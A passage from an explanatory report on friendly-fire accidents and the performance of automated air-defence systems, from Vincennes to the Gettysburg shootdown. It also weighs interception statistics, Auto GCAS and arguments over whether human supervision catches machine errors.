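The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, linking the air defences properly and giving operators more control over engagements. In Britain, the commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry asked for an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, and for a cockpit warning that covered every way the IFF could fail.

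The Army rewrote much of Patriot's software. It also tried moving the decision to fire from the two people in a battery's control van to a new centre at battalion headquarters, where officers would have more information. Hawley's team observed the training of the unit that was to test these changes until the summer of 2006. The soldiers completed the planned exercises but did not reach the required standard. In the test, shootdowns of simulated friendly aircraft were "still all-too-frequent", and many of the human errors of 2003 reappeared. The request to release the new software mostly omitted these problems.

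By 2017 Hawley reported some progress. The Army had accepted that Patriot was not always right and had added further checks before a launch. Instructors used incidents like those of 2003 to teach trainees how to question the computer's classification of a target. The Air Force still had the authority to approve Patriot's shots. But the courses were not much longer than before, and the Army still moved soldiers to other jobs before they were fully proficient at running an air battle.

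## In other accidents, was the mistake the machine's or the crew's?

In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the computer misclassified friendly aircraft and the crews trusted it, so the mistake was partly the machine's and partly the crews'. In other accidents, the fault lay more with one than the other. Sometimes a weapon did something that nobody on the spot intended, and sometimes people fired even though their equipment had given them correct information.

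### Guns that hit their own side

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 at the Lohatla training centre in the Northern Cape. The gun, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre Oerlikon, was one of eight standing 20 metres apart in a line. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reported that technicians had just repaired it and that the soldiers were using live ammunition for the first time in the exercise.

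The earliest press accounts suggested a robot out of control. The Mail & Guardian relayed a description of a "wildly swinging, computerised" gun spraying hundreds of shells until its magazine was empty, while an officer tried to stop it. Four days after the accident, the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, told parliament that the burst lasted one-eighth of a second. The two accounts can't both be right, because firing even 200 shells in that time would require a rate of 1,600 a second.

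The suspicion of a computer fault had some basis. Richard Young, who ran a South African defence electronics company, told ITWeb that he had seen one of these guns go out of control several times in firing trials. The testers had strung a rope between two steel poles to keep the gun from swinging, and it knocked the poles down. Young had also heard that Oerlikon warned against putting this model under fully automatic control. South Africa automated it anyway, and did so without the manufacturer's help because of an arms embargo.

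The South African Government's *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007) announced a police investigation with forensic experts and a separate military board of inquiry. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reported that the board found a part had broken on gun 124, where the lever that selects hand or motor drive met the gearbox that turns the gun from side to side. According to ITWeb, the police and the board both blamed a mechanical error and ruled out negligence and software as causes. A technical committee also found that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country.

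The mechanical explanation has better evidence. The board identified a broken part, whereas Young was describing trials, not the accident. A gun with a weak gearbox might also swing out of control in a trial. The armed forces had an interest in clearing their own upgrade of blame, but the police reached the same conclusion. Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) quoted an analyst from the defence publisher Jane's who had also expected a mechanical cause, though he suspected a jammed shell.

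Lohatla was a fatal machine failure, and people still cite it as an early case of a killer robot. But the investigators did not find that a computer had chosen a target, so the accident is no evidence about how well computers choose them. It does show that hardware, like software, can have shared faults. If the pin that failed abroad was of the same design, every gun of that type may have had the same weakness.

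No equipment malfunctioned in the Phalanx accident of 25 February 1991. Iraq fired two anti-ship missiles at the battleship USS Missouri in the northern Persian Gulf, and a British destroyer shot one of them down. Missouri had launched chaff, a cloud of metallised strips whose strong radar echo can lure a missile away from a ship. A nearby American frigate, USS Jarrett, had its Phalanx gun set to fire automatically. The gun fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit Missouri, but nobody died.

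The chaff evidently met the gun's criteria for a target, and nothing in those criteria kept the gun from firing towards a friendly battleship. People had chosen the automatic setting, with good reason because missiles were in the air, but nobody decided to shoot at the chaff. Of the accidents described here, this is the clearest case of an automatic weapon selecting the wrong target, and one of the least harmful.

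### The airliner that seemed to dive

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight to Dubai and had taken off seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian civil and military aircraft shared. Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time.

The American investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, had recordings of data from the ship's Aegis system, which showed that the radar had tracked the airliner correctly. The airliner climbed steadily after take-off, and its transponder sent a civilian code. Yet several people in the combat information centre, where the crew ran the ship's sensors and weapons, came to believe that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them.

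The mistake began when an operator reported a military IFF code that the crew associated with F-14s. Fogarty found no such code among the airliner's recorded signals. Most likely, the operator had left his equipment querying the area around Bandar Abbas after the airliner had moved on, and had picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. Another sailor checked a timetable but missed the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. Once people were calling the contact an F-14 over the ship's internal circuits, they tended to interpret later information to fit that label.

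In the final minutes, someone began calling out that the aircraft was descending and picking up speed, but the recordings show it was still climbing, at about 12,000 feet. The displays made this error easier to make. The large screens showed each contact as a symbol with a line for its course and speed, but left out its altitude. An operator had to read the altitude on a small separate display, which didn't show whether it was rising or falling. To work that out during a gun battle, he had to remember an earlier reading and compare the two.

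Investigators and later analysts have proposed two ways in which a climb could have become a dive:

- An operator may have read out the distance to the aircraft, which was shrinking, and others may have taken it for the altitude.
- The ships' linked computers had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to another aircraft far away, which was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have got a correct answer about the wrong aircraft.

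Neither explanation is certain. In both, the computer's figures were accurate and people attached them to the wrong thing.

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the crew to distort the data unknowingly. This clears Aegis only in a narrow sense, because its design left a tired crew to work out a trend that a computer could have calculated instantly. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed that the crew had erred but also wanted the altitude display improved. Still, the display can't have been the main cause of the error, since the captain of the frigate USS Sides, which was in the same area and following the same aircraft, judged that it was not a threat.

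Whether the airliner would have survived if Aegis had been in charge depends on the rules the crew had written for it. Aegis would have held fire if the rules required a target to be descending, or spared contacts sending a civilian code. It would have repeated the crew's error, and done so faster, under a rule to engage anything that a person had labelled an F-14.

### The launcher that was facing the wrong way

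Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 with two missiles on 8 January 2020 as it climbed away from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defence forces were expecting retaliation. Iran denied responsibility for three days before admitting it.

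The missiles came from a Tor, a short-range air-defence vehicle with its own radar. According to Iran's civil aviation authority, the crew had not realigned the vehicle with north after moving it, so the bearings on its screen were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing out of the international airport therefore appeared to be approaching the capital from another direction. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the approval his orders required.

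Unlike the crew of Vincennes, this operator was looking at false data. The misalignment rotated the whole picture around the launcher, which changed the direction of every contact but not its distance, height or speed. Those readings still fitted an airliner that had just taken off, and several other airliners had left Tehran that morning. Both errors in the Iranian account, the skipped alignment and the unauthorised shot, were human. A machine that checked its own alignment, or that could not fire without a code from headquarters, might have prevented the disaster.

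This account deserves less trust than Fogarty's because the state whose forces fired also ran the investigation. A Canadian forensic team found in 2021 that the attack had probably not been planned, but complained that Iran had not answered important questions, including why it had kept its airspace open that night.

### A cruiser and its own carrier's jets

USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as Vincennes, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea early on 22 December 2024. The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* describes Gettysburg as the most advanced ship of the class still in service, after a modernisation that included its air defences. Its job was to coordinate air defence for the ships around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. Hours earlier, the group had launched its first strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship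 missiles.

The F/A-18 was returning to the carrier when its crew saw a missile leave the cruiser Gettysburg. They assumed it was meant for a drone until it turned towards them. Both ejected just before it hit and were rescued. According to WVTF's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable accidents* (2025), the cruiser fired at a second F/A-18 after 92 seconds. That missile burned out and passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. WHRO (2025) reports that the cruiser was about to fire at a third when someone on board yelled "abort".

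The cruiser's crew had taken the jets for Houthi cruise missiles. Several of the systems that should have corrected them were faulty or unavailable, as The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts from the Navy's investigation:

- The ship's IFF equipment had failed intermittently during the voyage. It sometimes displayed out-of-date replies, and sometimes did not match replies to the right track.
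- Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had repeatedly dropped out.
- The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.
- A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the two jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and that observers on Gettysburg believed every friendly aircraft had already landed. The crew on duty wrongly believed that IFF and Link 16 were working. According to the Washington Times (2025), this was partly because the watch had changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know about the IFF fault.

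That gap in their knowledge mattered a great deal, because the meaning of a missing IFF reply depends on how often the equipment fails. Suppose that one in five unidentified contacts is a missile and the rest are friendly jets. Missiles never reply. With these invented figures, the results are:

| | IFF working well | IFF failing half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a friendly jet gives no reply | 1% | 50% |
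| Chance that a silent contact is a missile | 96% | 33% |

An operator who thinks the equipment is sound will be nearly certain that a silent contact is a missile. If the equipment is failing half the time, two out of three silent contacts are friendly. The operator can reason correctly from the screen and still be badly wrong, because the screen does not show how often the equipment fails.

The investigators nevertheless put most of the blame on people, especially the captain. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes their judgment that his decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They found that he had lost his grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. They also found that people across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. The admiral in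 command of the group should have stopped the second shot. According to Air Force Times, the group's watch captain gave no cease-fire order for almost five minutes after the first report of firing, even though someone had called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio.

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports a further criticism, that people throughout the chain of command had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This resembles the automation bias of the Patriot crews, except that Gettysburg's equipment mostly failed to show that the jets were friendly, and people made the other mistakes.

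The crew were also tired and had had little practice with the carrier. Some had been on watch for more than nine hours. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the accident with the rest of the group, and it had taken no part in planning that day's strikes. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to judge the combined risk of these problems.

Official accounts give different impressions of how much the equipment contributed to the shootdown. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the causes as too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser (speaking up when a superior is making a mistake) and poor cohesion in the group. Its summary of the shootdown does not mention the equipment. But officers who briefed reporters on the same day said the IFF problem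 was partly a software fault and affected other ships too. One of them told The War Zone that it was "not just a cruiser issue". Since the accident, the Navy has spent more than $55 million on correcting this and other deficiencies in Aegis.

So the fleet's ships shared a software fault, and one night it affected a ship whose tired crew did not know about it. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting in the region, and only Gettysburg is known to have shot down an American jet. This supports the investigators' emphasis on the crew, since other crews presumably coped with similar equipment. It is also what one would expect if the fault does harm only when several other things go wrong.

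If Aegis had fired by itself, it would have used the same bad IFF replies, and nobody would have been there to yell "abort" before the third shot. On the other hand, a program would not lose a warning when the watch changes, and it can be made to discount a failing IFF system. Nobody seems to have built that check into Gettysburg's equipment.

### Three fighters over Kuwait

So far, the least is known about the most recent case. CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three F-15E fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. It put the time at 11:03 p.m. Eastern time on 1 March 2026, which was just after seven in the morning on 2 March in Kuwait, the third day of the American war against Iran. All six crew members ejected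 and survived.

The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), though many people had taken "air defences" to mean missiles fired from the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* attributed the same account to people familiar with the matter, and AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* described a single jet that may have launched three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* said the damage to one of the F-15Es was consistent with a missile fired from another aircraft, but could not independently confirm the account. CENTCOM declined to comment while its investigation continued.

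If those reports are right, a pilot picked the targets and fired, and the missiles steered themselves. The accident would then be mainly a human error, like many others in air combat. Automation could still have contributed, for example if a computer had labelled the F-15Es as hostile, but that isn't in any of these accounts.

Within days of the loss, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) presented it as a warning about automated weapons. The article treats a Kuwaiti Patriot as the more likely culprit but concedes that people might never learn whether software or a person was to blame. It offers no evidence that AI was involved. It also describes as puzzling the idea that Patriot's software could confuse an F-15 with a ballistic missile, although Patriot crews attacked an F/A-18 in 2003 after the system reported it as one.

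The article usefully raises the question of whether the IFF transponders on all three F-15Es failed or the Kuwaiti side failed to recognise their replies. If one transponder in 100 is broken at any time, and they break independently, all three would be broken only once in a million flights. It is much more likely that a single cause affected all three aircraft, such as wrong codes, a fault in the Kuwaiti equipment or a pilot who did not check. The three losses were probably one mistake repeated within a short time.

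### What a list of accidents leaves out

| Accident | What the machine did or showed | What people did | Deaths | Official cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Tracked a climbing airliner correctly | Reported a diving F-14 and fired | 290 | Crew error under stress |
| Missouri, 1991 | Phalanx fired at friendly chaff | Left the gun in automatic mode | 0 | Gun engaged the chaff automatically |
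| Lohatla, 2007 | Gun fired on its own side after a part broke | Had just repaired it | 9 | Mechanical failure |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Showed wrong bearings | Skipped the alignment, fired without approval | 176 | Human error |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | IFF and data link faulty | Took jets for missiles and fired | 0 | Mainly the captain's decision, with poor training and faulty equipment |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Unknown | A Kuwaiti pilot reportedly fired | 0 | Under investigation in March 2026 |

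The three accidents that investigators blamed mainly on people killed 466, and the two in which a gun acted wrongly killed nine. The number of deaths depends mostly on what was hit, so these totals don't show that human error is 50 times as dangerous. Vincennes and the Iranian launcher happened to hit full airliners, and an automatic weapon that hit the same planes would have killed just as many.

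Counting accidents instead of deaths does not make the comparison much fairer, because people still approve most shots and so have far more chances to be wrong. Suppose that crews make 10,000 decisions about possible targets and get four wrong, while automatic weapons make 100 and get two wrong. A list of accidents would show twice as many human errors, but the machines' error rate would be 2 percent, 50 times as high as the crews' 0.04 percent. With other figures, the machines could have the lower rate.

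The true rates also depend on correct decisions, which seldom leave a record. Air Force Times mentions a chart in the Gettysburg investigation showing more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack Navy forces. There seems to be no similar count of the friendly aircraft that ships' crews in the Red Sea tracked, assessed and correctly left alone. Successful interceptions by automated weapons are better recorded, but they reveal little about how often the weapons fire when they shouldn't.

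In February 2024 a German warship fired at an American Reaper drone by mistake. According to a Business Insider article that Ubirata Online reposted, the missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned. A count of aircraft lost to friendly fire would leave out both the human mistake and the machine fault that offset it.

The way investigators assign blame also favours a finding of "human error", which may reflect where they stopped looking as much as what went wrong. As long as a person has to approve each shot, someone could always have refused, and investigators can truthfully name that person's decision as the cause. When a weapon fires by itself, the equivalent decisions were made by the people who designed it, bought it or switched it to automatic, perhaps years before, and an inquiry into a single incident will often not reach them.

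Secrecy limits the evidence further. CENTCOM's first statement about Gettysburg mentioned only the jet that the ship had shot down, and the Navy released its account of the other two jets almost a year later. The Navy blacked out many of the conclusions in its published investigation, which Breaking Defense found to be the most heavily redacted of the four reports that the Navy released on the carrier group's accidents.

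## Where do automated weapons do better than people?

Automated weapons are best at intercepting rockets, but a list of accidents leaves out successful interceptions. Computers can track an incoming rocket, predict where it will land and steer another missile into its path within seconds. People can't do this by hand, so the case for using computers here doesn't depend on comparing error rates.

### What makes a task suit a machine

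Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, has a task unusually well suited to automation. A rocket fired from nearby can land in well under a minute, so a person who stops to think uses up much of the time available.

The physics is also simple. Once its motor burns out, an unguided rocket is subject only to gravity and air resistance. Without air resistance, a rocket that leaves at speed *v* and angle *θ* travels a distance of

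*R* = *v*² sin(2*θ*) / *g*,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. An error of 1 percent in the measured speed therefore shifts the predicted impact by about 2 percent, or 200 metres on a 10-kilometre flight. That is usually enough to tell a town from an empty field, and the radar can improve the estimate as the rocket flies.

Few friendly objects fly like an artillery rocket, so firing at a false target will usually only waste an interceptor. Patriot batteries also fired at false targets in 2003, but many friendly aircraft were in the air, and three airmen were killed.

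Finally, Iron Dome's engineers get many chances to find mistakes. They test changes on a range, including the upgrade described in the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Iron Dome Receives Additional Upgrade*, and the system has faced tens of thousands of real targets since 2023. The Strategic Defense Initiative also involved short deadlines and simple physics, but its planners faced decoys and had no realistic way to test the shield.

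### Rockets and missiles over Israel

Iron Dome's success rate normally covers only the rockets that threaten populated areas, because the system is designed to leave the others alone. The National Interest's *Israel Just Put Doubts About the Iron Dome to Rest* gives figures for one campaign by Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an armed group in Gaza. Of every 100 rockets, about 17 misfired or came down in Gaza, 50 headed for open ground and 33 threatened populated areas. At the claimed interception rate of 97 percent, Iron Dome would have shot down 32 of those 33, or 32 percent of all the rockets.

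The gap was also wide in 2019, when the Israeli military claimed that Iron Dome had intercepted 86 percent of the rockets fired at urban areas. Janes reported that it had intercepted 240 of the 690 rockets that militants launched in 48 hours, or 35 percent.

Leaving harmless rockets out of the calculation is fair, because Iron Dome is supposed to ignore them. But if it wrongly predicts that a rocket will land in a field and does not fire, the published rate will be too high unless the military counts that rocket as a miss. Outsiders cannot tell from the totals whether it does so.

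The latest and highest claim for Iron Dome's interception rate comes from Yuval Steinitz, the chairman of its state-owned manufacturer, Rafael. In May 2026 he put the rate at 98 or 99 percent against Hamas and Hezbollah, which he said had fired some 40,000 rockets since October 2023, according to Reuters' *Iron Dome nearly 99% effective against incoming missiles, maker Rafael's chairman says*. The military had claimed about 90 percent in 2021, according to Lappin's *Iron Dome sustains interception rate*. Of every 1,000 threatening rockets, 10 would get through at 99 percent, compared with 100 at 90 percent. Upgrades may well have improved the system, but a manufacturer has an obvious interest in a high figure.

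Iron Dome mainly handles rockets and drones, according to Janes. Ballistic missiles from Iran are faster, and other systems, such as Arrow, mostly handle them. Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion* claims that in June 2025 the country's defences intercepted 86 percent of the ballistic missiles and over 99 percent of the drones launched towards Israel. JNS's *Despite cluster challenge, Israel maintains high interception rate against Iranian missiles* (2026) reported that the military claimed to have intercepted 92 percent of more than 400 missiles during the 2026 war.

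Steinitz said Iran had fired about 1,500 ballistic missiles in two rounds of fighting and that "only several dozens" were not intercepted. At the official rates, 120 to 210 of 1,500 would have got through. He may have left out missiles that the defenders allowed to fall on open ground, or he may have been speaking loosely.

### Ships in the Red Sea

The US Navy does not seem to have published a comparable rate for its ships in the Red Sea. It has announced no hit on a warship, though the Gettysburg investigators charted more than 200 Houthi attempts. If those were 200 independent trials without a hit, the chance of a hit would be below about 1.5 percent per attempt, at 95 percent confidence.

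Counting attempts is imprecise, however, because some of the missiles would have missed anyway. A person normally approves each Aegis shot, so the Navy's record is good evidence for crews working with computers, but not for computers working alone.

### Missiles and drones over Ukraine

The usual interception figures for Ukraine cover everything Russia fires, including missiles aimed at places with no defence that could stop them. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence claims in *Ukrainian air defense intercepted nearly 90% of aerial threats during large-scale attacks* (2026) that in June the defenders shot down 90 percent of drones, 40 percent of ballistic missiles and 89.4 percent of other missiles. The ministry took these figures from the Air Force's daily reports, so the Air Force was counting its own interceptions.

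The ballistic figure bears most directly on Patriot, because only its scarce interceptors can reliably stop these missiles, according to Euromaidan Press' *Year ago, Russia fired 28 ballistic missiles in month at Ukraine* (2026). But 40 percent is the national rate, not Patriot's success rate. If only half of the missiles came within reach of a battery with interceptors left, and Patriot stopped 80 percent of those, the national rate would be 40 percent.

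*Iskander*, a report by the British defence think tank RUSI, counts 345 attacks that included Iskander or Kinzhal missiles, the fast Russian types that Patriot is meant to stop. In 273 of these attacks, the defenders intercepted none of those missiles. Ukraine had only six Patriot batteries and many targets had none nearby, so RUSI cautions against reading this as 273 Patriot failures.

The rate also changed faster in 2026 than the software could plausibly have done:

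| 2026 | Drones | Cruise missiles | Ballistic missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 87% | 64% | 30% |
| April | 89% | 89% | 17% |
| June (large-scale attacks only) | 90% | 89% (all non-ballistic missiles) | 40% |

The February and April figures come from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation that keeps a database of the air war. The foundation linked the fall in April to a shortage of Patriot interceptors after heavy use in the war with Iran. The figures therefore depend on the supply of interceptors as well as on how good the computers are.

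The Ukrainian Air Force has also credited a single Patriot unit with shooting down more than 140 ballistic missiles by January 2026, according to Army Recognition's *How the US-made Patriot has become Ukraine's last line of defense* (2026). If the count is right, Patriot can repeatedly shoot down modern missiles. Calculating its success rate would also require the number of missiles the unit engaged but missed.

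People deserve some of the credit for the high figures in the other columns. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung notes that F-16 fighters, which are flown by pilots, play a central role in stopping cruise missiles. None of the Ukrainian or Israeli interception rates includes false engagements, so a defence could stop 99 percent of missiles and still endanger every friendly aircraft in range.

### How many Scuds did Patriot hit in 1991?

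Patriot's record in the 1991 Gulf War shows how much a weapon's reported success rate can change after the fighting ends. TIME's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* reports that General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, once put Patriot's record at 33 out of 33, and that President George H. W. Bush claimed 41 out of 42. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) traces how the Army then lowered its figures. Patriot had engaged about 44 Scuds, firing at least one interceptor at each.

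| Date | Who counted | Share of engaged Scuds |
|---|---|---|
| March 1991 | Army, successes | 96% |
| May 1991 | Army, successes | 69% |
| April 1992 | Army, successes | 59% |
| April 1992 | Army, warheads stopped, with "high confidence" | 25% (about 11) |
| September 1992 | GAO, strong evidence of a stopped warhead | 9% (about 4) |

Part of the difference lies in what counted as a success. Davis (1992) told Congress in *Operation Desert Storm* that the Army counted any Scud whose warhead Patriot had destroyed, disabled or pushed outside the protected area. It did not count damage from falling fuel tanks. In one of the Army's main sources, a warhead was assumed destroyed unless someone found damage on the ground, although some units never looked. A single engineer inspected the sites in Saudi Arabia days or weeks after the impacts, and by then soldiers had often filled in the craters. One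 photograph, supposedly of a disabled warhead, showed a fuel tank.

Patriot's computer added to the confusion by recording a "probable kill" when an interceptor exploded near the point where the target should have been. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*, the interceptor's fuse could go off at six times the distance needed to destroy a Scud, and the computer would still record a probable kill. Officials announced the first hit on 18 January 1991, but there had been no Scud. Radar interference from nearby jets had produced a false target, according to Defense One (2023).

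GAO's 9 percent includes only engagements with strong evidence of success, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found weaker evidence of success in another 16 percent of engagements and concluded that nobody could establish Patriot's true success rate, because the Army had not collected the necessary data.

Theodore Postol, the MIT physicist who later questioned the account of the Tornado shootdown, went further in *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War* (1992), using television footage to argue that the true interception rate could be far below 10 percent, possibly zero. An interceptor scattered about 1,000 metal pellets and had to explode within roughly 5 to 10 metres of a warhead to have a good chance of destroying it. In most of the attempts he studied, it exploded hundreds of metres away.

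He then tested the Army's earlier claim of 80 percent success in Saudi Arabia. Patriot fired about three interceptors at each Scud. If each has an independent chance *p* of hitting, at least one of the three will hit with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³. For this to equal 0.8, *p* must be about 0.42. The footage from Saudi Arabia showed about 25 misses and one possible hit, and the chance of exactly that result would be

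26 × 0.42 × 0.58<sup>25</sup>,

or less than one in 60,000. The calculation assumes that the interceptors were independent and that the cameras filmed a fair sample. Three interceptors aimed at the same piece of debris are not independent. But the conclusion survives this objection. Even if all the interceptors fired at a Scud always succeeded or failed together, one success in ten engagements would be extremely unlikely at a true rate of 80 percent.

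Other experts told GAO that the footage could not show whether a Scud had been hit, because a single television camera gives no sense of depth and 30 frames a second is too slow (*Postol's Video Analysis*, 1992). A Scud travelling at 2 kilometres a second moves about 67 metres between frames, so the explosion may appear behind it even after a hit.

This is a good reason not to read small distances from the footage, but it could not make a hit look like a miss of several hundred metres. In later work, Postol and his colleague George Lewis counted an attempt as a clear miss only if the apparent miss distance was at least three times the distance the Scud moved between frames. Sullivan and colleagues reviewed the technical objections and found them "largely wanting". They also found an "absolute contradiction" between the footage and the Army's scores. GAO had not carried out a technical review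 of the videos, so the judgment of Sullivan and colleagues deserves more weight on this point.

The Army's claims were therefore almost certainly much too high, though the exact success rate can no longer be determined. Patriot's task was also harder than its designers had prepared for. Iraqi engineers had lengthened their Scuds to increase the range, and the missiles tended to break up as they fell. The pieces acted as accidental decoys, and at least 45 percent of the 158 interceptors went after debris or false targets. After the war, the Army built data recorders into Patriot, as a general explains in Government Executive's *Army claims perfect missile interception record in Iraq war* (2003). The recorders are one reason to trust the Army's 2003 count of successes more.

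### Pulling a fighter out of a dive

Military software can also save lives by overriding a person. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. It uses satellite navigation to locate the aircraft and a digital map to find the height of the terrain ahead. If the projected path runs into the ground, the program waits until the last instant, then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The pilot does not need to act but can override the system, according to Defence Blog.

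*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from AFRL, the US Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The paper adds that 75 percent of F-16 deaths come from flying a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98 percent of these crashes. If both figures are right, the system could prevent about 74 percent of F-16 deaths, but this is the developer's forecast and has not been measured.

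The count of lives saved also comes from the developer, and in some cases the pilot might have recovered in time without the system. In other cases there is little doubt that the system saved the pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a pilot from an allied country who lost consciousness in an F-16 during a training manoeuvre. The system rolled the aircraft upright and he survived.

Avoiding the ground is much easier for a program than identifying an enemy. The ground stays still and surveyors have already mapped it, while an enemy can move, disguise itself or change its behaviour to defeat the program. The program does not have to detect whether the pilot is unconscious, confused or looking the wrong way, because the right action is the same in each case. Engineers can test it by raising the ground in the digital map and having the aircraft dive at this imaginary surface from a safe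 height.

Pulling up unnecessarily may spoil a manoeuvre, but failing to pull up kills the pilot. By the reasoning behind the firing threshold, the program should therefore act even when a crash is far from certain. Waiting until the last instant also keeps unnecessary interventions rare, since a pilot in control would normally have pulled up by then. When a weapon fires at an uncertain target, a mistake usually does more harm than an unnecessary pull-up.

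### Could robots obey the laws of war better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could eventually break the laws of war less often than soldiers do. He did not expect them to be perfect, and he wanted them to work alongside soldiers in narrow roles, not to replace armies.

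Arkin's main reason was that a robot has no need to protect itself. A frightened soldier may shoot first because waiting could get him killed, but a robot can wait for better evidence and risk destruction. It would also feel no anger or wish for revenge. Arkin thought it might avoid fitting new information to an existing belief, as he thought the crew of Vincennes had done. Robots serving alongside soldiers could also report crimes that the soldiers might conceal.

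Arkin drew his evidence about soldiers from a survey of more than 1,700 soldiers and marines that the US Army Surgeon General's office conducted in Iraq in 2006. About one in ten said they had mistreated civilians by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily. Forty-seven percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. Fifty-five percent of the soldiers and 40 percent of the marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. Those who were very angry or had lost a member of their unit were more likely to say they had mistreated civilians, which fits Arkin's point about emotion.

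The survey is good evidence that people fall well short of the rules, but most of its questions were about attitudes or about acts less serious than unlawful killing. It also has no data on how a robot would have behaved.

Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and block any that broke them. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, objected that such a program would have to distinguish civilians from fighters, which is the difficult part. If the robot's sensors mistake a farmer for a fighter, the governor will allow the shot. The law also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and nobody has a formula for that comparison.

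In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch gave the example of a mother running after her children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A person may understand the scene at once, whereas a robot might detect two armed figures and a third running towards it. The group also pointed out that emotions include compassion, which sometimes stops people from killing.

Arkin accepted that recognising civilians was an unsolved problem, and he wanted robots used only where they could do at least as well as soldiers. His argument is strongest for deliberate crimes, which a robot would have no motive to commit, and much weaker for mistakes. Suppose that in 10,000 encounters with civilians, soldiers shoot 5 on purpose and 20 by mistake. A robot would do better only if it shot fewer than 25 by mistake, an error rate below 0.25 percent. If it recognised civilians 99 percent of the time and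 shot the rest, it would shoot 100.

Testers would need about 1,200 realistic encounters without an error to show with 95 percent confidence that a robot met that standard. An encounter with frightened civilians in a war is very hard to stage, unlike a dive towards imaginary ground. No machine seems to have shown this kind of judgment under such conditions in a published trial.

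## Does a human supervisor catch the machine's mistakes?

Armed forces usually offer a compromise between trusting the machine and doing without it, in which a person either approves each attack or watches and can stop it. If this works, the weapon combines a computer's speed with a person's judgment.

To catch a mistake, a supervisor needs time to think before the weapon fires, enough practice to recognise that something is wrong, and information from outside the computer, because anyone who sees only the computer's picture will see its errors too. The American officers who rejected the false attack warnings of 1979 and 1980 had all three, while the Patriot crews of 2003 had little of any of them.

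To stop a machine's error, a human supervisor must have the right information, notice the problem, and act in time. A weakness at any of these steps can make supervision fail. Suppose each step succeeds in 80 percent of the cases that reach it. The supervisor will then stop 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, of the errors.

### What automation leaves for people to do

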